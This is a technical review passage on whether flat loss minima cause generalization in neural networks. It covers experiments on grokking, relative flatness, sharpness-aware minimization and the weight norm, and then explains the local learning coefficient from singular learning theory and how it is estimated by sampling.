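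## Whether flatter solutions cause generalization

The timing of a curvature change cannot show whether flatness makes a network generalize, so some researchers have changed flatness deliberately. Flatness could be necessary, meaning that no network generalizes without it, or sufficient, meaning that flattening a memorizing network makes it generalize. It could also be neither, and only speed up generalization in networks that would generalize anyway.

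Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained networks to avoid flat solutions and found that they generalized worse. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, Mohnish Harwani trained networks toward flat solutions and found that very flat networks still failed to generalize. Together, the results are consistent with flatness being necessary for generalization but not sufficient. However, both experiments also changed other things, mainly the networks' confidence and the size of their weights.

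### Relative flatness

Han and colleagues used a measure that corrects for the size of the weights. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, introduced it under the name relative flatness. It describes one layer at a time. If w_s is the row of weights that produces the layer's output number s, and H_{s,t} is the block of the Hessian that holds the second derivatives with respect to rows s and t, then

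relative flatness = Σ_{s,t} (w_s · w_t) · trace(H_{s,t})

Confusingly, a low value means a flat solution.

In the toy network, the second layer has a single weight b, and the second derivative of the loss with respect to b is a². The layer's relative flatness is therefore a²b², which equals 1 wherever ab = 1, although the Hessian trace varies widely along that curve.

Changing a layer's weights in proportion to their size has the same effect as changing the signals that enter the layer. In the toy network, raising b by 10% and raising a by 10% both raise the output by 10%. So when relative flatness is low, the loss barely changes if those signals shift a little. If a new example produces nearly the same signals as a training example and has the same label, the network will probably get it right.

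Petzka and colleagues proved a version of this for networks at a minimum of their training loss. If the signals change by a small fraction δ of their size in random directions, and the correct labels stay the same, the loss rises on average by about δ²/(2m) times the relative flatness, where m is the number of signals entering the layer. To extend this result to generalization, they assume two conditions. The training data must be representative, meaning that the signals from training examples cover those that new examples will produce. The labels must also be locally constant, meaning that small changes in the signals do not change the correct label.

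"Relative Flatness and Generalization" tested the condition that labels be locally constant on synthetic data, with 100 datasets at each degree of separation between the classes. The less locally constant the labels were, the weaker the correlation between relative flatness and the generalization gap, until it disappeared. On 110 trained image classifiers, relative flatness correlated with the gap better than the Hessian trace or the weight norm did. The formal bound is much weaker, because one of its factors shrinks only as n^(−2/(4+m)), where n is the number of examples and m is the number of signals. With 128 signals, a hundred times more data would lower that factor by only 7%.

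Both conditions are hard to meet in modular arithmetic. Raising one of the inputs by 1 always changes the answer, so neighbouring numbers do not share labels. The conditions can hold only if the network has learned internal signals that rearrange the inputs, which a memorizing network has not. Han and colleagues estimated that the signals became more representative during grokking, just as validation accuracy started to rise. Petzka and colleagues' theory therefore gives no reason to expect a flat memorizing network to generalize.

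### Training against flatness

Han and colleagues first tracked relative flatness in a two-layer transformer that learned modular arithmetic with strong weight decay. Relative flatness stayed high while the network memorized and fell sharply around the time generalization started. They compared this with neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's internal signals to gather into one tight cluster per class, and found that the clusters had already begun to tighten during memorization. The curves are averages over three seeds, so they cannot show whether relative flatness drops later in seeds that generalize later.

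To test whether flatness plays a causal role, they subtracted a multiple of the relative flatness from the training loss, which pushes the network towards high values of it. An image classifier trained this way on CIFAR-10 fitted its training data but reached only about 60% validation accuracy, compared with about 78% for normal training. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class image dataset, a vision transformer reached about 38% instead of 43%. Two small language models fine-tuned to rate the sentiment of sentences lost 6 and 8 percentage points. In other runs, they removed this term partway through training, and validation accuracy climbed back to the normal level. They compare this delayed rise to grokking and conclude that flatness is necessary for generalization.

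The authors acknowledge that the penalty conflicts with fitting the labels. For the last layer under cross-entropy, they computed relative flatness with a shortcut, averaged over the training examples:

relative flatness ≈ ‖W‖² · ‖φ‖² · (1 − Σ p_c²)

Here W is the matrix of last-layer weights, φ is the list of inputs to that layer, and p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. The final factor measures the network's uncertainty, and is 0 when the network is certain and 0.9 when it gives ten classes equal probability.

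The penalty therefore pushes towards large weights and uncertain predictions, while cross-entropy pushes towards confident ones. Cross-entropy outweighs a weak penalty, which then stops having any effect, while a strong penalty can make the weights grow until training breaks down. Han and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of φ at 1 and capping the norm of W at 50 for CIFAR-10 and 150 for ImageNet-100.

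The penalized networks were close to these limits, which means they were almost as uncertain as possible. On CIFAR-10, the largest possible relative flatness is 50² × 0.9, or 2,250, and the network was at 2,210 just before the penalty ended. On ImageNet-100, the maximum is 22,275 and the network was at 22,213. If the CIFAR-10 network spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, it gave the correct class a probability of only about 22%. The figure could be nearer 42% if the reported value includes an adjustment that Han and colleagues made inside the penalty to exaggerate uncertainty. Either way, normal training would have made the network almost certain of the examples it got right.

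The strength of the penalty explains this. The penalty was 0.01 times the relative flatness and could lower the total loss by up to 22.5, while giving all ten classes equal probability raises cross-entropy only to 2.3. The networks ended up far from a minimum of cross-entropy, so Petzka and colleagues' theorem does not apply to them. Their poor validation accuracy may have come from the penalty overriding most of the information in the labels, which is hard to separate from any effect of sharp curvature.

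The recovery after the penalty ended has a similar problem. At the same time, Han and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold on CIFAR-10, started a schedule that gradually lowered it, added weight decay and stopped fixing the length of φ. Some of these changes often improve generalization on their own. Making the same changes while keeping the penalty would show how much they contributed.

Some of the additional runs also contradict a strict reading of "necessary". With a penalty a tenth as strong, relative flatness stayed high, but validation accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With the original penalty and a cap of 20 on the weights, relative flatness was also high and accuracy was about 75%. Even the network with 60% accuracy did far better than the 10% expected from guessing. Still, this penalty can lower accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points. Not every extra penalty does this,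 since one against neural collapse left both accuracy and relative flatness unchanged.

Harwani objects to relative flatness itself, because it can change with confidence while the predicted classes stay the same. In the two-class example, multiplying the last layer's weights by 5 lowers relative flatness about 90-fold, the same factor by which it lowered the curvature of earlier layers. Han and colleagues similarly proved that in a network with complete neural collapse, relative flatness falls exponentially as the last layer's weights grow, even though the signals don't change.

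The objection does not apply to rescaling between layers, because such rescaling changes ‖W‖² and ‖φ‖² by reciprocal factors. But adding the same vector to every class's weights changes ‖W‖² without changing any of the probabilities. This is another flaw in the shortcut, but not in the exact definition, where these contributions cancel.

### Training for flatness

Harwani trained one- and two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and 113, using 30% of the number pairs as training data. The networks were trained with no regularization, SAM alone, weight decay alone, or both. SAM's radius, the size of the neighbourhood it searches, took nine values from 0.01 to 1.25. With five seeds per setting, there were 400 runs. A run counted as generalizing once its training and validation accuracy were both above 99%.

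None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalized, and neither did any of the 20 without regularization. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, 99% did. Most of these 200 also used SAM, but weight decay alone succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. The averages for the one-layer network on addition modulo 113 show how little flatness had to do with success:

| Training | Seeds that generalized | Mean epoch of generalization | Top eigenvalue | Relative flatness |
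|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0 of 5 | – | 0.0021 | 48 |
| SAM, radius 0.05 | 0 of 5 | – | 0.00016 | 1.0 |
| Weight decay | 5 of 5 | 5,538 | 0.055 | 9.2 |
| Weight decay and SAM, radius 0.05 | 5 of 5 | 3,055 | 0.115 | 46 |
| Weight decay and SAM, radius 1 | 5 of 5 | 1,639 | 1.27 | 2,072 |

The network trained with SAM alone failed to generalize, even though its top eigenvalue was about 350 times lower than that of the network trained with weight decay alone. This is good evidence that a low top eigenvalue is not sufficient for generalization. The relative flatness column supports the same conclusion, with a value of 1.0 for a network that never generalized.

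The experiment's implications for flatness in general are less clear because all these runs used cross-entropy, where growing confidence alone lowers both the top eigenvalue and the relative flatness. SAM alone may have found solutions that were flat mainly for this reason. Harwani also reports the top eigenvalue divided by the squared weight norm, but this does not correct for confidence. Repeating the runs with squared error would correct for it.

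The failed runs differed in validation accuracy. It was about 31% without regularization in this setting and reached 45% with SAM at a radius of 0.75, although seeds differed by about as much as the improvement. More training might have helped some of the failed runs, as it did in Power and colleagues' run without weight decay.

The table also bears on whether generalization requires flatness. All five networks trained with weight decay and SAM at a radius of 1 generalized almost perfectly, even though their relative flatness ended at about 2,000, close to the value that Han and colleagues' penalty produced on CIFAR-10. The unregularized networks ended at 48 and memorized. No single threshold on relative flatness separates the two groups. However, these values come from the last checkpoint and vary widely between seeds, so they do not contradict the drop that Han and colleagues saw within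 runs.

The two-layer networks are a poor basis for comparing flatness. The five trained on addition modulo 113 with weight decay alone ended with an average top eigenvalue of about 59,000. All five had earlier reached 99% validation accuracy, but their final average was 88%. So at least some had lost part of their ability to generalize by the time Harwani measured their curvature, and the high eigenvalues may reflect that instability.

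### Faster grokking with SAM

Adding SAM to weight decay made networks generalize earlier, which is the best evidence that seeking flatness can speed up grokking. The largest median speed-up was fourfold for the one-layer network on addition modulo 97, 3.4-fold for the same network modulo 113, and 2.0-fold and 1.6-fold for the two-layer networks. A larger SAM radius usually helped up to a point and then became less useful.

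These figures count epochs, but each SAM step computes two gradients instead of one. Measured in gradient computations, the best speed-up is about twofold for the one-layer networks. At their best settings, the two-layer networks gained nothing on one task and lost about 20% on the other.

Harwani found the same pattern in image and text classification, where the networks can generalize without special regularization. The accuracy that counted as generalizing was sometimes low, at 60% for handwritten digits and 54% for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where guessing gets 50%.

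The speed-up does not come from reaching a flatter final solution. In the one-layer networks, weight decay with SAM usually left a higher top eigenvalue than weight decay alone, and at a radius of 1 on addition modulo 113 it was more than 20 times higher. SAM may have kept the curvature low earlier in training, but testing this would require eigenvalues from before and during the transition. SAM also has other effects, and Harwani cites theoretical work in which it mainly penalizes the size of the gradient. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with noise in the weights have the same ambiguity.

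### Two networks with the same trace

Harwani also proved that a memorizing network and a generalizing one can have exactly the same Hessian trace, and did so by constructing both networks by hand. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. Suppose d = 10, which gives 1,024 possible inputs, and the training set contains n = 50 of them.

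The memorizing network has one ReLU neuron per training example. Its ten input weights copy the example, its bias is −9, and its output weight is the correct answer. On its own example, the neuron computes 10 − 9 = 1, so the network outputs that answer. On any other input, at least one number differs, so the neuron computes at most 8 − 9 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The network gets all 50 training examples right and outputs 0 on the other 974 inputs.

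The generalizing network has only four neurons, one for each combination of signs of the first two numbers. Each neuron has a bias of −1 and non-zero weights on only those two of the ten input numbers. Exactly one neuron is active on any input, and its output weight is the product of the two signs, so the network's output is correct on all 1,024 inputs.

The Hessian trace is 12 for both networks. With squared error and every example fitted exactly, the trace is the average squared length of the output's gradient. In each network, one neuron is active on each example. The gradient's nonzero entries are one for that neuron's output weight, ten for its input weights (including those that are currently zero) and one for its bias. Each entry is +1 or −1, so their squares sum to 12.

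The generalizing network has a much smaller weight norm. A memorizing neuron contributes 10 + 81 + 1 = 92 to the squared norm, so 50 of them contribute 4,600. A generalizing neuron contributes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so four of them contribute 16. Memorizing even one example adds more to the squared norm than the entire generalizing solution does. Weight decay therefore favours the generalizing network, although a penalty on the trace would not distinguish the two.

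The theorem covers the same construction with the input weights and biases multiplied by any scale r and the output weights divided by r. Both networks then have trace r² + (d + 1)/r², and the generalizing one has the smaller norm if there is enough training data. The theorem does not show that training would reach either network.

The top eigenvalues also differ, and by this measure the generalizing network is sharper. In the memorizing network, each example affects the weights of a different neuron, so the trace of 12 splits evenly into 50 eigenvalues of 0.24. In the generalizing network, examples share neurons and their curvatures add up. With 50 examples and four neurons, at least 13 examples must activate the same neuron. Their gradients agree in the entries for the output weight, the bias and the first two input weights. Along the direction that combines these four entries, the curvature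 is at least (13/50) × 4 = 1.04, so the top eigenvalue is more than four times that of the memorizing network.

| | Memorizing network | Generalizing network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 50 | 4 |
| Correct on new inputs | No | Yes |
| Hessian trace | 12 | 12 |
| Top eigenvalue | 0.24 | At least 1.04 |
| Squared weight norm | 4,600 | 16 |

This weakens Harwani's explanation for SAM's speed-up. In a simplified model of SAM, a direction with curvature λ behaves as if its curvature were λ(1 + γλ), where γ grows with the radius. A memorizing solution can therefore be stable under gradient descent but unstable under SAM, which would push the network out of it. But λ(1 + γλ) grows with λ, so at the same scale, any SAM setting that makes the memorizing network (curvature 0.24) unstable also makes the generalizing one (curvature 1.04) unstable. Training could still settle on a generalizing solution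 at another scale, but the theorem does not show that it would.

### Sharp generalizing solutions and undirected noise

Acharya and Dhakal (2026), in *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition*, also argue that the generalizing solution in modular addition is sharper than the memorizing one. Networks that grok this task often represent numbers as waves and add them by combining the waves. Acharya and Dhakal argue that this method needs precisely matched frequencies and phases, so small changes in the weights do more damage than they would in a network that has memorized the answers.

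They explain the delay through the optimizer. For AdamW, they approximate the highest curvature at which training is stable as

(2/η) · (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, v is the running average of squared gradients and ε is Adam's small constant. After the network has memorized its training data, the gradients are tiny and the limit is low, so the optimizer cannot settle in a sharp region. The limit rises as v grows, and the network can then enter the generalizing solution. In a small network on addition modulo 41, the delay lasted about 200,000 steps, and the generalizing solution's top eigenvalue was 721 times the initial limit.

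That ratio is less striking than it sounds, because the initial limit leaves out √v, which makes it 2ε/η. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the initial limit would be 0.0002, and 721 times that is only 0.14. Acharya and Dhakal tried values of ε from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹, which at that learning rate would give initial limits from 0.00002 to 2,000. A more direct test of their claim would compare the top eigenvalues of the memorizing and generalizing solutions at equal confidence.

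They also describe v as accumulated noise, but they used the full training set at every step, so there was no random variation between batches. v therefore measured only the size of recent gradients. Gradients grow when a network leaves its current solution for any reason, so a rise in v at the transition may be a result of the transition.

Acharya and Dhakal tested whether noise alone could cause grokking by training networks with ordinary gradient steps plus random noise of equal strength in every direction. The networks reached 60 to 80% accuracy at one noise level, better than without noise, but never generalized perfectly in a million steps. This kind of noise tends to favour regions with a low Hessian trace, so the result is weak evidence that seeking flatness is not enough to cause grokking. It is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which noise helped networks that also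 had weight decay.

Networks can generalize without the uneven step sizes of adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which give each weight its own effective learning rate. In *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 37 using plain gradient descent on the full training set, with no momentum and only slight weight decay. It grokked within 210,000 steps. Acharya and Dhakal's conclusion that generalization needs uneven step sizes is therefore too strong, although the use of squared error in the 2026 experiment may explain part of the difference between the results.

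### Weight norm as a confounder

In Torkamani and colleagues' run, the weight norm began to fall before validation accuracy began to rise. A falling weight norm could both help the network generalize and change its curvature, so flatness and generalization would move together without one causing the other.

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) argues that the weight norm drives grokking. In transformers trained on modular addition and multiplication with AdamW, the norm shrank exponentially after memorization, and the delay before grokking grew in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of the memorizing solution's norm to the final norm. All 20 multiplication runs grokked. At the fitted rate for multiplication, about 0.17% per step, the norm takes about 1,400 steps to fall tenfold and about 2,800 to fall a hundredfold.

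This relationship follows almost automatically if the norm decays exponentially and the network generalizes when the norm reaches its final value. So it shows that the two events coincide, but a network might also reach a low norm because it has found a solution that needs smaller weights. Changing the decay rate is a better test, and Acharya and Dhakal found that stronger weight decay made networks grok sooner.

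The norm does not cleanly separate the networks that generalize, either. Harwani reports the top eigenvalue and its ratio to the squared weight norm, and dividing the eigenvalue by this ratio gives a rough value for the squared norm. For the one-layer network on addition modulo 113, the squared norm was about 4,400 with weight decay, 4,700 without regularization and 3,900 with SAM alone at a radius of 0.05. Only the networks with weight decay generalized. In the other three settings, the squared norm with weight decay was roughly 10 to 50% of its unregularized value, as the theory predicts. Harwani also cites grokking with a different optimizer at much higher norms than AdamW needs, and limits the claim about norms to AdamW and SAM.

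Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, measured how much of the link between curvature and generalization comes from the weight norm. They trained small networks to predict properties of molecules and proteins, and tested them on data that differed from the training data. The tasks were ordinary regression, without grokking. For 642 networks, they multiplied the squared weight norm by the Hessian trace to get a rough version of relative flatness for the whole network. They correlated this product with the generalization gap, controlling for learning rate, width and depth.

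| Quantity | Cell permeability | Solubility in fat | Protein fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm × trace | 0.24 | 0.33 | −0.41 |
| Squared norm alone | 0.18 | 0.31 | −0.21 |
| Trace alone | −0.02 | −0.17 | −0.52 |
| Trace, controlling for squared norm | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.49 |

A positive number means that networks with lower values had smaller gaps. On the two molecular tasks, the weight norm accounts for most of the correlation, and the trace adds almost nothing. On the protein task, by contrast, networks with higher curvature had smaller gaps. The test proteins in that task all had higher fitness than any in the training set, so the networks had to extrapolate.

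A second protein task shows that a flat network can be useless. About a quarter of the networks had collapsed and gave the same output for every input, so their curvature was very low. Choosing the network with the lowest top eigenvalue picked a collapsed one in all 20 repetitions.

Nagarsekar and colleagues' decomposition could be applied to grokking. Researchers could record the weight norm and training loss at every checkpoint and check whether, after accounting for both, relative flatness still predicts when each run generalizes. A stronger experiment would train networks with different SAM radii while rescaling the weights after each step to keep their norm fixed. If a larger radius still made networks generalize earlier, a shrinking weight norm could not be the explanation.

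## Degeneracy and the local learning coefficient

Rescaling the weights changes most of the curvature measures discussed so far, and a zero eigenvalue can mean either that the loss is exactly flat in that direction or that it rises slowly. The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids both problems in theory, but researchers have to estimate it by sampling, and the estimates depend on the Hessian's eigenvalues and the sampler's settings.

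### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC at a minimum of the loss. Take a small ball around the minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε approaches zero, this volume shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, and the whole number m is called the multiplicity. In the simplest cases m is 1 and the logarithm disappears. If the LLC is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby weight settings are almost as good as the minimum.

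For a network with one weight x and loss x², the loss is below ε when x is between −√ε and √ε. The valley is 2√ε wide, so the LLC is 1/2. For the loss x⁴, the valley is 2ε^(1/4) wide and the LLC is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the first valley is 0.02 wide and the second is 0.2 wide. The table gives the size of the low-loss region for several losses, counting only weights between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Size at ε = 0.0001 | Size at ε = 0.000001 | Shrinks by a factor of | LLC |
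|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 | 1/2 |
| x⁴ | 0.2 | 0.063 | 3.2 | 1/4 |
| 0 (exactly flat) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x² + y² | 0.00031 | 0.0000031 | 100 | 1 |
| x²y² | 0.22 | 0.032 | 7.1 | 1/2 |

The loss x⁴ has second derivative 12x², which is zero at the minimum, x = 0. The Hessian there is the same as for a constant loss, but the LLC is 1/4 instead of 0.

The low-loss region of x²y² is a cross along the two axes. Its area is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so the LLC is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2. Because of the logarithm, the area shrinks only 7.1-fold in the table, rather than the 10-fold an LLC of 1/2 alone would give.

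When the loss is a sum of terms that involve separate weights, the terms' LLCs add up. A loss that is quadratic in all d weights has an LLC of d/2, the highest value possible at a minimum of a smooth loss. We can therefore think of the LLC as half the effective number of directions, where a quadratic direction counts as one, a quartic direction as a half and a flat direction as zero.

### Bounds from the Hessian rank

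Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved that the LLC is at least half the Hessian rank. Their proof starts from the splitting lemma, which says that near a minimum where the Hessian has rank r, we can choose smooth coordinates u and v in which the loss above the minimum is

‖u‖² + R(v)

Here u has r coordinates, and R is never negative and has zero second derivatives at the minimum. Since R can only add to the loss, every point with loss below ε also has ‖u‖² below ε. The volume of the set where ‖u‖² is below ε shrinks as ε^(r/2), so the volume of the low-loss region inside it shrinks at least as fast.

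The LLC also has an upper limit, which *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives as (d + r)/4, where d is the number of weights. R starts with fourth-order terms at the earliest, because a function with third-order leading terms would be negative on one side of the minimum. Each of the d − r directions in v therefore adds at most 1/4 to the LLC. For a network with a million weights and a Hessian rank of 1,000, the two limits are far apart, at 500 and 250,250.

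Muta and Imaizumi worked out an example with 26 weights in which the rank and the LLC do not match. A linear network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs has to copy its first input to its first output and keep the other outputs at zero. One hidden unit is enough for this, and the other has no effect as long as all its incoming weights or all its outgoing weights are zero.

| Weights of the spare unit | Hessian rank | Half the rank | LLC |
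|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming zero, outgoing not | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Outgoing zero, incoming not | 21 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Both zero | 12 | 6 | 7 |

When both sets of weights are zero, changing only one of them leaves the function unchanged. Changing both raises the loss by a fourth-order term, as in x²y². This term doesn't affect the Hessian at that point, but it adds 1 to the LLC. The third solution is therefore flatter than the first when measured by Hessian rank, but equally flat when measured by the LLC.

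In most networks, the eigenvalues fall gradually towards zero, so it is hard to tell how many are non-zero. Muta and Imaizumi suggest using twice the LLC as the cutoff for how many to count. In small networks with GELU units, a smooth relative of the ReLU, twice the estimated LLC was roughly an upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues. Their results for ReLU networks, which do not meet the theorem's smoothness condition, were unclear.

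### Changes of coordinates

In the toy network with output ab, the Hessian trace is about 50 times larger at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). The region with loss below ε is a strip along the curve ab = 1, and at ε = 0.0001 the strip is about 0.02 wide at (1, 1) and 0.0028 wide at (10, 0.1). But shrinking ε 100-fold makes the strip ten times narrower at both points, so the LLC is 1/2 at both.

Lau and colleagues proved this for any smooth change of coordinates that has a smooth inverse and preserves the loss. Near the minimum, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂. The new volume is therefore between c₁V(ε) and c₂V(ε), and its exponent is the same. The proof relies on ε approaching zero, because the volume at any fixed ε can change.

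Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network is a change of this kind, so the LLC doesn't have the weakness that Dinh and colleagues found in the top eigenvalue and the trace. But two solutions that compute the same function can still have different LLCs, as the first two solutions in Muta and Imaizumi's example do (7 and 10.5). No smooth change of coordinates turns one of these solutions into the other.

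The LLC also depends on how the network represents functions. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one weight w and output w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is a very simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the correct answer is f₁, the loss near w = 1 is quadratic and the LLC is 1/2. If it is f₂, the loss near w = 0 grows as w¹⁶ and the LLC is 1/16. The lookup table is simpler by this measure because the model can represent it with a very imprecise weight. A low LLC therefore means that a solution is simple for a particular model to represent, even if the function itself is complicated.

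### Jumps as the amount of data grows

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can compute the same function. The theory describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every weight setting instead of choosing one. The probability of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL(w)), where n is the number of training examples and L(w) is the average loss on them.

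The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total probability, before normalization. The region with the lowest free energy is therefore the most probable. For the region around a minimum w*, it is

free energy ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n + constant

The middle term comes from the volume of the low-loss region. A weight setting whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum has almost no probability, so the relevant region is the one with loss within ε = 1/n of the minimum. Its volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n, up to a constant.

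With little data, a solution with a low LLC can be the most probable even if another has a lower loss. As n grows, the loss term grows faster than the LLC term, and the probability shifts to a solution with a lower loss and a higher LLC. This shift does not happen if one solution has a lower loss, LLC and constant than the other, because it is then more probable at every n.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, using a network with 18 weights. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is non-zero at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Each input has an arrow in the plane of these two numbers, and at good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The best solution is a hexagon. In a pentagon solution, the network ignores one input.

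In the hexagon, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions are curved and the LLC is 8.5. In the pentagon, the two weights and the bias of the ignored input can vary as well, so the LLC is 7. The losses are 0.0482 for the hexagon and 0.0687 for the pentagon, and the constants are about 6.38 and 3.62. The two free energies are equal when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

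which gives n ≈ 601. Chen and colleagues then sampled from the Bayesian distribution for different amounts of data. The samples changed from mostly pentagons to mostly hexagons between 600 and 700 examples, close to the prediction.

The predicted value depends heavily on the constants, which Chen and colleagues estimated from the prior alone. Without them, it would be about 445. The change is also more gradual than the word "jump" suggests. If only these two solutions compete, the formula gives the hexagon a probability of 10% at about 480 examples and 90% at about 720.

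The formula does not predict when a network will change during training. In the formula, n is the amount of data, which stays fixed during an ordinary training run. The optimizer also has to move a single setting of the weights from one solution to the next, and it may meet a barrier on the way.

Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, enough for the hexagon to be the most probable solution. The runs plateaued near known solutions, and at each transition the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose. Most of the 30 runs had no transition, and none went from the pentagon to the hexagon. They hypothesize that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but some Bayesian transitions never happen in training. For two of the transitions they observed, they could not determine whether a counterpart exists. Hoogland and colleagues describe the connection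 with Bayesian learning as an analogy.

The LLC has a similar connection to generalization. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, cite Watanabe's result that the expected test loss in Bayesian learning exceeds the lowest possible loss by about λ/n. For λ = 8.5 and n = 1,000, this is 0.0085. For networks trained in the ordinary way, Muta and Imaizumi proved a bound, valid near the best solutions, on the gap between training and test loss. Its main term is 96 · √(2λ/n), multiplied by constants that depend on the problem. If those constants are 1, the term is 12.5 in this example and falls below 1 only with more than about 157,000 examples. The bound grows with the LLC but is too loose to predict how well a small network will generalize.

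### Estimating the LLC by sampling

The LLC is known exactly for only a few models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes it for any polynomial loss in two weights, and there is an exact formula for deep linear networks. For other networks, researchers estimate the LLC from the free-energy formula.

Watanabe showed that we can approximate the free energy by sampling weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where β = 1/log n, and averaging nL(w) over the samples. Subtracting nL(w*) from this average and dividing by log n leaves approximately λ. Lau and colleagues adapted this into a local procedure:

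1. Start at the trained weights w* and record their loss on the training set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a random batch, multiply it by nβ, and add γ(w − w*), which pulls the weights back towards the starting point.
3. Move the weights against this sum by half the step size η, and add random noise with variance η to each weight.
4. Repeat the second and third steps thousands of times. The weights wander around w* and spend more time where the loss is low.
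5. Discard the early part of this chain of weight settings, called the burn-in, and average the loss over the rest.
6. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ. The result is the LLC estimate.

The noisy gradient steps are called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). If the loss rises only a little as the weights move, the estimate of the local learning coefficient is low. Since the procedure uses only gradients, it takes about as much compute as continuing to train for the same number of steps. The estimate is not guaranteed to converge to the correct value.

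### What the estimate measures on a quadratic loss

Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic around w* and its Hessian has eigenvalues h. If the chain is long and its steps are small, the displacement along each eigenvector follows a bell curve with variance 1/(nβh + γ). The loss from that direction is then on average ½h/(nβh + γ), and multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

LLC estimate = ½ Σ nβh/(nβh + γ)

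An eigenvalue much larger than γ/(nβ) adds almost exactly ½ to the estimate, and one much smaller adds almost nothing. The estimate is therefore half of a soft count of the eigenvalues above γ/(nβ), while the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Twice the estimate is MacKay's effective dimension, an older measure from Bayesian statistics that is never larger than the Hessian rank.

With a threshold of 0.01, three sets of ten eigenvalues give very different results:

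| Eigenvalues | Top eigenvalue | Trace | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100, nine of 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Ten of 1 | 1 | 10 | 4.95 |
| Ten of 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

The first network has the larger trace but the smaller estimate, because almost all of its directions are flat. The third network has nearly the same estimate as the first, although its trace is 10,000 times smaller.

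The estimate also measures degenerate directions that the Hessian misses. For the loss x⁴, the formula would give zero, but the sampler uses the actual loss. Without the pull towards w*, the average of nβx⁴ is exactly 1/4, the correct LLC. With 50,000 training examples and γ = 1, the estimate is about 0.25. With γ = 100, it is about 0.16, because the stronger pull keeps the weights too close to the minimum.

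The threshold depends on n and γ, so estimates from different experiments are not directly comparable. Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, giving a threshold of about 0.0002. For a network trained on handwritten digits, they used γ = 100, giving a threshold of about 0.018.

A model's growing confidence can also lower the estimate. A drop of about 90-fold, as in the two-class example, would take an eigenvalue from 0.1 to 0.0011 and reduce its contribution at a threshold of 0.01 from 0.45 to 0.05.

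The length of the chain matters too, because the weights spread slowly in directions with small eigenvalues. In some CIFAR-10 experiments, Lau and colleagues ran the estimates with η = 0.0000002 for 3,000 steps and kept the last 10%. On a quadratic loss, ignoring batch noise, a direction with eigenvalue 0.26 would reach only half of its full contribution by those last steps. The threshold in practice would therefore be more than 1,000 times the 0.0002 given by the formula. Eigenvalues far below it contribute in proportion to their size, as they do in the trace. A very large γ has the same effect, so an estimate with a short chain or a large γ partly measures the trace.

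In those experiments, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, although most networks reached a training loss near zero. Lau and colleagues interpret this as a preference for simpler solutions. But Cohen and colleagues and Wei and Schwab found that the learning rate and the batch size also change the Hessian's eigenvalues, so lower curvature may account for part of the pattern. Measuring the eigenvalues at the same checkpoints and putting them into the quadratic formula would show how large that part is.

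### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks are the largest models whose exact local learning coefficients are known. Furman and Lau randomly generated more than 500 of them, with between about 1,000 and 100 million weights, and the estimated coefficients were close to the exact values at every size. The estimates remained accurate when they started from a solution found by training.

This is good evidence that the method can work at scale, but the test was favourable in some ways. Furman and Lau chose the sampler's settings separately for each range of sizes and used chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps, though some chains still diverged. The inputs ranged from −10 to 10, which increases the curvature and makes sampling easier. The exact formula gives the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, so the solution they sampled around could have a higher one.

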